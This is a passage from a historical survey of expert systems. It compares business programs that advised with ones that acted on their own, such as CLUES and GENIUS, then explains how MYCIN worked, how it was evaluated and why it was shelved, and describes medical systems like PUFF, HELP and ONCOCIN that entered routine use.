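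For most accounts, the program advised and the analyst decided. But managers had a control panel that let them give the program more authority when the number of accounts was unexpectedly high, so that it resolved certain cases with no person involved. The program got more of the decisions because the analysts had less time, not because its rules had improved, much as IBM's program took over when people left the building.

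### Approving the loan

Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, began using CLUES (Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System) in February 1993. Underwriting means deciding whether a loan is an acceptable risk. CLUES used information from the loan application, the credit report and the valuation of the house. According to Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner (1995) in *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*, the program then either approved the loan or referred it to a human underwriter. Countrywide paid out the approved loans without further review.

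So CLUES could approve a loan or pass it to an underwriter, but it could not refuse one. An earlier news report, American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*, gives the same two outcomes for the planned system. It says an approval could take as little as 10 seconds, against up to 40 minutes by hand. By 1995 over 300 branches were using the program to process more than 8,500 loans a month. That is only about one loan per branch per working day, but the time saved was still significant if the program eliminated most of those 40 minutes. The total includes loans passed to underwriters, so it overstates the number that CLUES decided.

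### Why a program might approve but never refuse

The way the rules work explains much of this. A lender can write down conditions that together make a loan reasonably safe, such as a steady income, a decent deposit and a clean credit record. A borrower who meets them all is probably a good risk, but one who misses a condition may still be a good risk for a reason the rules don't cover. For example, a borrower's debts might look too high because of a car loan that ends next month. Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe (1995), in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System*, make the same point about General Electric's mortgage insurance business, where a loan outside the published guidelines could still be prudent.

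Meeting the conditions is therefore a reason to approve, but missing them is a weak reason to refuse. Sending every case that fails a condition to a person also helps with the problem of the propped-open freezer, because an odd case often fails at least one condition and so reaches someone who can see what is odd about it. It doesn't help when the odd case looks ordinary, such as when a forged payslip showing a steady income satisfies the income rule.

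There are also commercial and legal reasons for sending flagged applications to an underwriter. A refusal loses a customer, and an underwriter can sometimes save the deal by asking for a larger deposit or a missing document. According to American Banker, flagged applications were to go to the underwriter with suggestions for solving their problems. American law also required lenders to give applicants reasons for turning them down, and borrowers who suspect discrimination complain about refusals.

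Countrywide let CLUES approve loans but left refusals to its underwriters. The size of the lender's possible loss does not explain this choice, because a bad loan can cost far more than the profit lost by refusing a good one. If Countrywide had wanted people to guard against the more expensive mistake, it would have kept approvals for them. For the applicant, though, a wrongful refusal may be the more serious mistake.

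### The same job, done as advice

GENIUS is the best comparison with CLUES because it judged similar applications in the same years but only gave advice. Its users at General Electric decided whether to insure a mortgage against the borrower's default. In busy periods they handled about 2,000 applications a day, each putting about $25,000 of the company's money at risk.

The program combined rules with a scheme for weighing evidence. It broke the application into parts, such as the borrower's assets, and scored each fact by how strongly it counted for or against the application. It combined the scores for each part into an opinion such as "good" or "poor", which became a fact in the part above it. The final result was one of four recommendations: approve, minor review, in-depth review or decline. The screen also showed the reasons, because the underwriters had to be able to justify their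 decisions to their customers, the lenders.

In the first month, underwriters agreed with 98% of GENIUS's recommendations to approve. This is weak evidence that they would have made the same decisions on their own, because they had probably read the recommendation before deciding, and a busy underwriter needs a good reason to disagree. If the figure is right, the underwriters' review changed about one in fifty of the approvals, so most would have come out the same if General Electric had given GENIUS the power that Countrywide gave CLUES.

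GENIUS processed some 800,000 applications in two years, or about 33,000 a month. That is almost four times the monthly figure for CLUES, even though GENIUS had less authority. Part of its purpose was to pick out applications that didn't need an extensive review, so even here people were meant to check the easy cases only lightly.

### Three that stayed advisers

The Dipmeter Advisor, from the oil services company Schlumberger, interpreted readings from a tool lowered down a borehole to measure how the layers of rock tilt. It used the pattern of tilts to suggest what lay around the hole, such as a fault or an ancient riverbed. A specialist worked through the interpretation with the program and could change its conclusions along the way. An oil company might then use the finished interpretation to decide where to drill.

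Syntelligence, a company founded by two of the builders of the mineral-hunting program PROSPECTOR, sold one program that advised on bank loans to businesses and another that advised on underwriting their insurance. A loan officer considering a manufacturer had to judge its managers, market and accounts, and much of the lending program's input was the officer's own opinion of these. The program organised those opinions and rated the risk, but the officer made the decision. Home loans are much more alike, which may be why CLUES could approve them from three standard documents.

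Campbell Soup's system advised on faults in the giant cookers that sterilise cans of soup. Texas Instruments built it in the mid-1980s from the knowledge of Aldo Cimino, an engineer with over forty years' experience who was close to retirement. When a cooker went wrong, a plant worker answered the program's questions and got a suggested cause and repair.

The Campbell system could only advise, because it had no connection to the cooker and the repair might call for a wrench. Its advisory role therefore doesn't show that Campbell distrusted it. A worker with no other source of expertise might well do whatever it suggested, so the program could have had more influence than its formal role implies. But the worker could also see at once if a suggestion made no sense, and would soon know whether the cooker was running.

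### Where the cases fall

| System | Output | Who acted on it | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES/MVS at IBM, by day | Commands to a mainframe | An operator | Advice |
| YES/MVS at IBM, by night | Commands to a mainframe | The program | Action alone |
| Expert Operator at General Motors | Commands to mainframes | The program, after a trial period for each new rule | Action alone |
| LINKman | Changes to a cement kiln's fuel, feed and air | The program, while operators left it on | Action alone |
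| TOPAS-ES at AT&T | Tests of telephone trunks and a diagnosis | The program ran the tests | Action alone, for the tests only |
| MAX at NYNEX | Where to send a repair technician | The program, with hard cases going to an administrator | Action with referral |
| Authorizer's Assistant at American Express | Decisions on card charges | The program in some cases, an authorizer in the rest | Action with referral |
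| CLUES at Countrywide | Loan approvals | The program for approvals, an underwriter for the rest | Action with referral |
| Credit Assistant at American Express | What to do about a risky account | An analyst, or the program in some cases when volumes were high | Advice, sometimes action with referral |
| GENIUS at General Electric | Whether to insure a mortgage | An underwriter | Advice |
| Dipmeter Advisor at Schlumberger | Interpretation of rock layers | A specialist | Advice |
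| Syntelligence's two advisers | Rating of a business loan or insurance risk | A loan officer or underwriter | Advice |
| Campbell Soup's cooker adviser | Likely fault and repair | A plant worker | Advice |

Some business systems made decisions that people had made before, on matters as different as a cement kiln and a mortgage, but many others only advised. The table can't show which kind was more common, because it lists well-known cases and people tend to write about programs that did something striking. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found mostly simple systems in British companies, so advice may well have been the usual arrangement.

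The software does not distinguish the systems that acted from those that advised. The Authorizer's Assistant, MAX and CLUES, which acted, all ran on tools from Inference Corporation, but so did the Credit Assistant, which mostly advised.

The work the programs did is a better guide to which acted and which advised. Those that acted handled a steady stream of similar decisions and usually got their facts from other machines. The Syntelligence and Campbell systems handled cases one at a time and relied on a person to supply the facts. That person was already there to make the decision, so automating it would have saved very little. GENIUS was an exception. It had a steady stream of similar cases and facts that were already in a computer, but General Electric still had it advise.

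## How MYCIN worked and why it never reached the wards

MYCIN was designed for doctors to type in facts about seriously ill patients, much as workers typed facts into Campbell Soup's adviser. Its builders at Stanford worked on it for most of the 1970s and tested its advice more carefully than most developers tested their expert systems, but they set it aside without trying it on a ward.

### Choosing a drug before anyone knows the microbe

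A patient with a severe infection often can't wait for the laboratory to identify the microbe, which may take a day or two. The doctor has to start treatment on a guess that covers several possible microbes, including unlikely ones that are too dangerous to ignore. Giving every available drug would be unsafe, because antibiotics can be toxic and can lead to a second infection. Allergies, age and poor kidney function rule out some drugs and change the dose of others.

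The doctor has some early clues. A dye test called the Gram stain sorts bacteria into two groups, positive and negative, and a microscope shows whether they are rods or spheres. The patient's history also helps, since a burn or a recent operation makes some infections more likely.

MYCIN grew out of a plan for a program that would monitor antibiotic prescriptions and warn about poor ones. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the project by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, describes how the plan changed. Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist at Stanford, was working on a system that warned doctors about harmful drug interactions, and he discussed a similar program for antibiotics with Buchanan and Shortliffe, then a medical student. It would have needed extensive knowledge of antibiotics and data from three Stanford computers, in the pharmacy,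 the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. They decided to build the part that held the expert knowledge first and let doctors type in the facts, partly to avoid linking the computers.

Both programs would only have given advice. The monitor could have detected a bad prescription automatically, but MYCIN was useful only if a doctor decided to consult it.

### From a goal to a question

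MYCIN's knowledge base held about 450 rules and another 1,000 or so facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter. A typical rule, which van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints in both English and computer code, goes like this:

- IF the organism is Gram-negative,
- AND it is rod-shaped,
- AND it grows without oxygen,
- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

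MYCIN chained backward from its main goal, which was to find which organisms needed treatment. One rule for this goal required the organism to be causing significant disease, so MYCIN searched for rules about significant disease. One of those required that the organism was not a contaminant that had got into the sample by accident, so MYCIN searched for rules about contaminants. It continued in this way until it reached questions that it asked the doctor.

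In van Melle's sample session, the patient is a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The doctor types that the organism is a Gram-negative rod, that it probably entered through the gut, and that the patient has a fever but no burns. After 50 or 60 questions, MYCIN lists four likely bacteria, including *E. coli*. It recommends gentamicin, one drug that covers all four, and calculates the dose from the patient's weight.

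Simple backward chaining sometimes made the program look stupid. If a rule had a condition about pregnancy, MYCIN might work through the rule's earlier conditions before determining that the patient was a man. The builders added a few forward-chaining rules to draw obvious conclusions immediately, and a check for conditions already known to be false. Doctors who tried the program complained that its questions came in an unfamiliar order. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the book, explains that the builders responded with a fixed set of opening questions about each new culture or organism, although a few might be unnecessary in a particular case.

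The builders chose backward chaining largely to avoid having to interpret English. If the program asks all the questions, the answers can be a word or two. But a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for MYCIN to ask about it. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, wrote an addition that let the doctor begin by describing the patient, but it never worked well enough to include.

MYCIN's final choice of drugs involved comparing many combinations, a task that did not suit rules. In the later version, an ordinary procedure generated possible treatments and rules evaluated them.

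### Certainty factors

The specialists who supplied MYCIN's knowledge said that a finding "suggests" a diagnosis or "lends credence to" it, but rarely that it proved one. The builders first tried to record the strength of each link as a probability, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the book's chapter on the subject, describes how they came to reject a purely probabilistic reading. They instead used certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (no evidence either way) to +1 (certainly true).

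Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives an example of a rule with three conditions. The organism is certainly Gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8), and may well be one that grows in oxygen (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these numbers, 0.6, and multiplies it by the strength of the rule, 0.8. The conclusion that the organism belongs to the same family as *E. coli* gets a certainty factor of 0.48.

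Suppose another rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN combines two positive factors, X and Y, like this:

X + Y(1 − X)

Here that gives 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.48 + 0.26 = 0.74. The new evidence closes half the gap between 0.48 and certainty. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, and positive evidence can never push it above 1.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first MYCIN added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule at 0.8 would lower it to 0.199. The program treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so one contrary rule could cancel all the support. From about 1977 it divided the result by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers, ignoring signs. In this example, dividing 0.199 by 0.2 gives about 0.99.

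The builders knew the scheme had weaknesses. Weak evidence adds up quickly, so ten rules at 0.2 each combine to 0.89. Two rules that rely on the same underlying fact can count it twice. The numbers also mixed likelihood with importance, so a factor of 0.74 doesn't mean a 74% chance. *Pseudomonas*, for instance, often kills burned patients and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight to make sure the treatment covered it.

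In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper, two members of the Stanford group, tested whether the exact numbers mattered by rounding the certainty factors in all the rules and rerunning ten meningitis cases. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 changed the list of suspected organisms in three cases but did not change any prescription. Allowing only 0, 0.5 and 1 changed the list in nine cases but the prescription in only three. One antibiotic can kill many kinds of bacteria, so MYCIN could be wrong about the microbe and still choose the same drug. Rounding would have mattered much more in a field where each diagnosis had its own treatment.

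According to the encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model*, certainty factors became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the method's limitations and recommended replacing it with belief networks, which represent similar links but follow the rules of probability.

### Asking the program why

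MYCIN's builders assumed that doctors wouldn't take advice from a program they couldn't question, so they let a doctor type WHY or HOW to look through its record of the rules it had used.

In one exchange that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN displays a question about whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints an explanation that the answer will help to decide whether the organism is a contaminant, followed by the rule. A second WHY brings up the explanation that this bears on whether the organism is causing significant disease. A third brings up the rule that an organism causing significant disease needs treatment.

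HOW does the reverse, tracing a conclusion back to its grounds. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's identity, the program replies that the doctor was unsure when asked, so it used a rule. The rule pointed to a type of streptococcus with a certainty factor of only 0.29. An answer like this is useful because it shows the doctor how little evidence supports the conclusion.

MYCIN was a shallow system, so it could show its rules but not the medical reasons behind them. This was partly why its builders decided not to publish the rules for doctors and students. The rules also left out much common sense. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it.

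### Three tests of its advice

The builders formally tested MYCIN's advice three times. For Shortliffe's 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 cases and approved of just under 75% of what the program did. A second study used ten specialists, half of them from other institutions, and again found about 75% approval. This disappointed the builders, who thought a majority of experts should approve of MYCIN's performance in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients.

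MYCIN's score was hard to interpret because nobody knew what a human specialist would get. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and some seem to have held that against it. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the book's chapter on these studies, quotes a complaint that the computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the third test, which dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student each prescribed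 for every patient from a written summary. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from outside Stanford, who had all published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

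| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
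| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% compares with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. Some short accounts give the program 69%, which matches neither its 65% nor its seven cases out of ten. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable microbe, but they did this by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective. In the three cases where it did not get approval from a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of them wanted a different drug or a combination.

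MYCIN finished two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member, but a few more cases could easily have reversed that, so it would be a stretch to say that it beat the specialists. A later analysis of the same data also scored the eight judges, by matching their own prescriptions with ones that the other judges had rated. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them did better than MYCIN. The comparison is rough, since some of their prescriptions had no match, but it suggests that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists and not quite as good as the best people in the country.

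The result was still impressive, but the test was narrow. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are very few, though they add that the program had done well on several hundred others. Someone had already examined each patient and decided which facts belonged in the summary. Everyone also knew that the patient had infectious meningitis, whereas a doctor on a ward may see a fever and a headache with some other cause. Nobody treated a patient on MYCIN's advice, so we can't tell from the study whether patients would have done better.

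### Why the builders put it away

MYCIN's builders never offered it to doctors for regular use, so it would be wrong to say that doctors rejected it. The builders had planned to try it on the wards, but in late 1978 they stopped active work on the program and kept it on a research computer for demonstrations and student projects.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives their fullest explanation. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have found it easier to phone a specialist. Using MYCIN meant finding a free terminal, logging on and typing answers to the 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. MYCIN ran on a shared computer, and when that computer was busy the program paused between questions, so a session could take half an hour or even an hour.

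The obvious remedies would have taken a lot of money or work. The builders considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory computers, which they had avoided at the start, but decided they didn't have the resources and that a research computer could not give doctors a reliable service anyway. (PUFF, a later program built on MYCIN's inference engine, took readings directly from medical instruments.) Giving MYCIN its own computer would have required a powerful machine. Rewriting it for a cheaper one would have meant abandoning Interlisp, the language it was written in. The Stanford group had just converted part of another large program in this way and knew how much work it was.

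MYCIN's coverage was also too narrow. It dealt with meningitis and blood infections, and a doctor would not keep up the habit of consulting it for an occasional case. Adding more infections would have made it useful more often, but it would also have made the sessions even longer, because the number of questions went up as the knowledge base grew.

Doctors also did not feel they needed the program. Studies had found that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most were satisfied with their own choices. Those at a teaching hospital like Stanford's, with specialists nearby, may have needed help less than others. MYCIN's builders found they were designing it mainly for doctors outside the universities, whom they did not meet day to day.

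The project was also losing staff and funding. Two of its infection specialists, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. Government agencies interested in medicine wanted a finished product they could send to hospitals, and thought that adding more infections mostly meant copying sentences from textbooks. After the first three years, the project found funding only for its computer science work. The builders admit that their own interest had also shifted toward computer science. They wanted to write a new program that addressed flaws they had found in MYCIN's design, and had little enthusiasm for studying how to introduce the old one.

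MYCIN's developers said the deciding reason was that they expected doctors to find the program unacceptable "for mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice. They thought they could have overcome the departures, the lack of money and their own boredom, because MYCIN was running and a clinical trial would have taken relatively little extra work.

No trial ever tested this prediction, but it was probably right. An hour at a keyboard is a long time for a doctor with an acutely ill patient, and the sample session of 1978 shows how many questions the doctor had to answer. But the builders were writing in 1984, while working on ONCOCIN, a cancer treatment program designed to avoid these problems, so they had some reason to dwell on them. *Major Lessons from This Work* also calls the lessons "unanticipated", but in 1974 Shortliffe and colleagues had already listed speed, accessibility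 and ease of learning as requirements for doctors to accept a program. The builders knew these requirements early on and built a program that did not meet them, as research groups often do when the research is going well.

### The story that liability stopped it

According to a popular account, MYCIN stayed off the wards because nobody could say who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient. There is some basis for this. Yu and colleagues ended their 1979 paper with a list of unanswered questions, which included the legal implications, the cost, the effect on patients and whether doctors would accept the program. *Major Lessons from This Work* also mentions legal liability, but as a reason doctors would want explanations, since they could be negligent if they prescribed a drug without understanding why.

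Neither of the two chapters that explain the decision gives liability as a reason. The builders admitted to unflattering reasons, such as losing interest, so they had no obvious motive to hide one that blamed the law. They made the decision themselves, and their account includes details that others could check. An open question from 1979 supports the liability explanation, but no hospital, lawyer or insurer is known to have objected.

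Liability might still have stopped MYCIN if it had come close to advising on real patients. A hospital's lawyers would have had many more concerns about it then than when it was only running on a research computer.

### Out of date within five years

Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success in the meningitis test to its up-to-date knowledge. In one case the best treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, and the program's advice on drugs and doses was more recent than any textbook's. They credited this to frequent additions and changes to the knowledge base, which the builders had stopped making by the time the paper came out in September 1979.

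Over the next five years, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins changed the treatment of several common infections. They worked against many kinds of bacteria and were less toxic than older drugs. MYCIN's rules predated them, so a hospital that installed the program unchanged in 1984 would have received treatment advice from 1978 that did not include these drugs.

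## Medical systems that did enter daily use

While MYCIN's rules were going out of date on a research computer, a few hospitals were using other expert systems every day, though most doctors had no reason to notice them. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. This was true of consultants, which doctors turn to with difficult cases, but the programs in daily use did more routine work, such as writing up a breathing test or checking a new prescription against the patient's blood results.

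### Lung tests in San Francisco

The lung laboratory at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco had instruments that measured how much air a patient's lungs held, how well the patient could move it in and out, and how well oxygen passed into the blood. A physiologist interpreted the numbers and dictated a report on which disease they suggested and how severe it was. The physiologists had wanted a program to do this for years but couldn't reduce their criteria to a straightforward procedure. Using EMYCIN, MYCIN's inference engine without the knowledge of infections, they and a Stanford team built a small working version within months. *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) describes what became of it.

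One of PUFF's rules compares two measurements with the values expected for a healthy person of the same sex, height and weight. In slightly simplified form it goes like this:

- IF the flow of air in the middle of a breath out is 35 to 45% of the expected value,
- AND the total amount breathed out is more than 80% of the expected value,
- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.5) of moderate obstruction,
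- AND the report should include a sentence about reduced flow indicating moderate obstruction.

PUFF assembled its reports from stock sentences, which worked because physiologists tended to use the same phrases from one patient to the next.

The team developed PUFF on the same research computer as MYCIN, then translated the rules into BASIC, a simple programming language, so that PUFF could run on the hospital's own small computer. MYCIN's builders had been unwilling to attempt such a conversion. PUFF was much easier to convert, with 64 rules at first against MYCIN's 450 or so, although the hospital version later grew to 400. The translation made the two versions incompatible, and a change to one was sometimes hard to make in the other.

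PUFF read the measurements it needed from files already in the hospital's computer, whereas MYCIN would have needed a doctor to enter them. The physiologist read PUFF's draft on a screen, edited it if necessary and printed it for a physician to sign. PUFF handled about ten patients a day and had interpreted more than 4,000 cases since 1979.

About 85% of PUFF's draft reports went through unchanged. Most of the others needed only an added sentence comparing the results with the patient's earlier visits, which PUFF could not represent. The load was ten short reports a day, few enough for a physiologist to read, so careless review is a less likely explanation for the unchanged drafts.

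The team also tested PUFF formally. They adjusted its rules on 107 old cases until its diagnoses agreed with those of the expert who had supplied the rules, then ran the program unchanged on 144 new cases. That expert and a physician from another medical center interpreted the same 144 cases separately. Two diagnoses counted as agreeing if they were no more than one grade of severity apart, so "mild" matched "moderate", though "normal" did not match "mild". PUFF's diagnoses agreed with its own expert's 96% of the time and with the outside physician's 89% of the time, while the two physicians agreed with each other 92% of the time.

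PUFF therefore agreed with the outside physician nearly as often as another specialist did. It agreed even more often with the expert who had taught it. For example, the outside physician found poor transfer of gas into the blood in 35 patients, the expert in 53, and PUFF in 52. The test can't show which physician was right, but if the expert made this diagnosis too readily, so did PUFF.

The American research community that produced MYCIN had put only one program besides PUFF into routine use by the end of the field's first decade. Weiss, Kulikowski and Galen describe in *Developing Microprocessor-Based Expert Models for Instrument Interpretation* how they built it at Rutgers University and moved it onto a microprocessor. It interpreted readings from a laboratory instrument that measures blood serum proteins after an electric current has separated them. Like PUFF, it didn't need a doctor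 to sit at a terminal and ask for advice.

### Comments on blood tests in Sydney

In 1984 Garvan-ES1, named after the Garvan Institute in Sydney, began writing comments on thyroid test results. Laboratories often add such comments because the test measures several hormone levels, and a family doctor may not know how to interpret an unusual combination. The system wrote about 6,000 comments a year, or some two dozen per working day. The doctor who ordered the test could disregard the comment.

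Garvan-ES1 is better known for being hard to maintain, a problem Compton and Jansen traced to the way experts explain their decisions. They argued that experts justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on what they are being asked to rule out. A specialist explaining why a patient has an underactive thyroid gives one set of reasons to a colleague who suspects a laboratory error and another to one who suspects a drug. Each set is adequate in its context, but when an engineer adds the reasons to a knowledge base as general rules, they interfere with rules from other conversations.

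Their remedy was ripple-down rules, in which every correction is an exception attached to the rule that went wrong. In the shop freezer example, the defrosting rule gives the wrong answer if somebody has propped the door open, so the expert adds "unless the door is open, in which case shut it" to that rule. The engine checks the exception only after the original rule has matched, so the change cannot affect any case the rule didn't already cover, and the expert doesn't need to know the other rules.

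PEIRS, the successor to Garvan-ES1, used this structure for a wider range of tests, including arterial blood gases. A staff pathologist with no programming skills did all the upkeep as part of his ordinary duties. Within nine months of operation, PEIRS had over 950 rules, or about five new ones per working day. The method was clumsy when a report needed several comments, because the pathologist had to add much the same rule more than once. Easy upkeep did not guarantee long use. *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the index to an online list from the 1990s, lists PEIRS as decommissioned in an entry dated October 1995 and PUFF as still in routine use in an entry from 1993.

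There is some recent evidence on whether comments of this kind help patients, regardless of who or what writes them. *Adding interpretative comments to results of thyroid function tests*, by Mallorie, James and colleagues, compared results from people taking thyroid hormone tablets at two English hospital trusts, which had similar patients and used the same instruments. Only the Buckinghamshire laboratory added comments. From 2016 to 2023, 83.4% of its results for the main thyroid test were in the normal range, against 83.9% in Oxford. This suggests that correct comments do not necessarily change treatment, but it is hardly a fair test of Garvan-ES1, since doctors treating a known thyroid problem need a comment less than doctors facing a puzzling new result.

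### Warnings nobody had to ask for

LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City built something very like the prescription monitor that the Stanford group had put aside in favour of MYCIN.

HELP was the hospital's general computer system, with a knowledge base attached. It handled test orders, results and charges, and had 361 terminals for 520 beds. *Bringing HELP to the clinical laboratory*, a 1987 lecture by Clayton, Evans and colleagues, explains that storing a new fact in a patient's record triggered any rules that used it. This is forward chaining, with facts coming from across the hospital. Conclusions also went into the record, where they could trigger further rules.

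HELP has detailed rules for detecting pneumonia caught in hospital. They run whenever the laboratory reports pus or bacteria in a patient's sputum, or a radiologist reports signs of infection on a chest X-ray. If the patient has had surgery and the X-ray signs appeared between three and ten days later, HELP produces a message that the patient may have hospital-acquired pneumonia. This information comes from different departments, and a busy doctor could easily fail to put it together.

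When a pharmacist entered a new prescription, HELP checked it against the patient's other drugs and laboratory results. The antibiotic gentamicin, for example, can damage the kidneys, so HELP warned the pharmacist if the patient's kidney tests were already poor or if nobody had ordered a kidney test within 48 hours. The pharmacist decided whether the warning was valid and, if so, told the doctor, who decided what to do.

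Doctors changed the prescription after about 95% of the warnings. This figure reflects the work of both the program and the pharmacist, who could discard warnings that made no sense, but it is still remarkably high for advice that doctors had not requested. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this is because most warnings to experts concerned an oversight or something that one of several doctors hadn't passed on. Few warnings needed a long explanation, since a doctor who has overlooked a kidney test can see the point at once.

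HELP also sent the infection control staff a daily list of patients to check. In a two-month trial, staff using the list found more hospital-acquired infections than staff using the usual methods, and took 35% as long. During the same two months, the program identified 37 patients who weren't receiving a suitable antibiotic and 31 who could have had a cheaper one that worked as well. These results come from HELP's own builders, but they measure something closer to patient care than MYCIN's tests did. The builders said a clinician made the final decision in every case.

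### Cancer drugs at Stanford

ONCOCIN was the Stanford group's own attempt to do better than MYCIN. Patients at Stanford's cancer clinic often took part in experimental treatment plans, called protocols, which set out the drugs for each visit and how to adjust the doses if, for example, the patient's white blood cell count fell. The protocols were long and complicated, but they were already written down, so the builders could take most of their rules from them. Oncologists on the team added rules for unusual situations.

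Doctors at the clinic already filled in a large paper form, the flow sheet, at every visit. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes how the builders put a copy of this form on a screen for doctors to fill in. They added a 21-key keypad, laid out like a push-button telephone because every doctor had used one. While the doctor typed, a second program worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready by the time the form was complete. The doctor could accept or change it, and then signed a printed note for the patient's file. Doctors spent five to seven minutes per visit at the terminal instead of filling in the paper form.

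The clinic began using ONCOCIN in May 1981, and the doctors soon disliked parts of it. The program interrupted them with extra questions, so the builders moved these to a later part of the form and made them optional. It also required a reason for every dose change, even when the doctor had only rounded the dose to suit the size of a pill. The oncologists on the team then set a range for each drug within which changes needed no explanation. If the dose from the previous visit fell within the acceptable range, ONCOCIN now recommended it again. The most popular addition was the printed note, which didn't draw on the program's expertise but saved the doctor from dictating one.

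A team of 29 people did all this work, but ONCOCIN was used rather little. At first it ran on three mornings a week. Later it was available whenever one of its patients came in, but it covered only some of the clinic's protocols, and in 1984 its builders still called it "an exception to the daily routine". They mention formal studies of the doctors' attitudes, the completeness of the records and the quality of the treatment decisions, but give no results.

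### From a diagnosis to a reference book

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was much more ambitious and was meant to diagnose almost anything in internal medicine. It used a profile of each disease, listing the associated findings, instead of if-then rules. Each finding in a profile had two numbers, one for how often patients with the disease have the finding and one for how strongly the finding suggests the disease. For fever in pneumonia, the first number would be high because most patients have it, and the second would be low because many other illnesses also cause fever. A separate weight recorded how important each finding was to explain, so the program gave massive bleeding priority over a sore back.

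INTERNIST-1 scored every disease against the patient's findings and ranked them. Unlike an earlier program of the same type, it could also set aside some findings for a second disease. According to Schwartz and colleagues, programs that matched patients to profiles often performed impressively but were unfit to act as consultants. A profile describes how a disease usually looks, but not how it changes from week to week or how a second illness or an earlier treatment can disguise it, and difficult cases tend to be difficult for these reasons. The programs also could not explain their conclusions.

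INTERNIST-1's disease profiles turned out to be more useful than its diagnoses. They gave a number for how often a finding occurs in a disease, where a textbook may only say "frequently". The program's successor, QMR (Quick Medical Reference), let doctors look up these profiles themselves, and could still list possible diseases for a set of findings. Schwartz and colleagues noted that such lists were usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much, and were best used as a checklist to make sure nothing had been forgotten.

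QMR lasted as a reference work. It did less than INTERNIST-1 was supposed to do, and doctors could use it without trusting its judgment. In *Evaluation of long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge base*, Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) studied how long-term maintenance affected the existing parts of QMR's knowledge base. Five physicians who were not among the original developers updated 15 disease profiles, and the researchers compared each profile before and after the update.

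Another problem is that nobody knows how often staff used the programs they had to choose to consult. ACORN advised senior nurses at Westminster Hospital in London on whether patients with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit. *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, the online list, describes it as in routine use from 1987 to 1990. The 15 users said they consulted it in 77% of suitable cases, but the patients' records contained clear evidence of use in only 23%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, as the nurses might not always have filed a printout. Many other claims of "routine use" rest only on the users' word.

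### Results that no person reads

Unlike the medical systems described so far, VALAB did not leave the decision to a person. Pierre Valdiguié and colleagues at a university hospital in Toulouse built it to take over the tedious job of checking patients' laboratory results before they are sent out. A specialist normally looks through the results for signs of errors, such as a mixed-up sample or a faulty instrument. A big laboratory has thousands of reports to check, and nearly all are fine.

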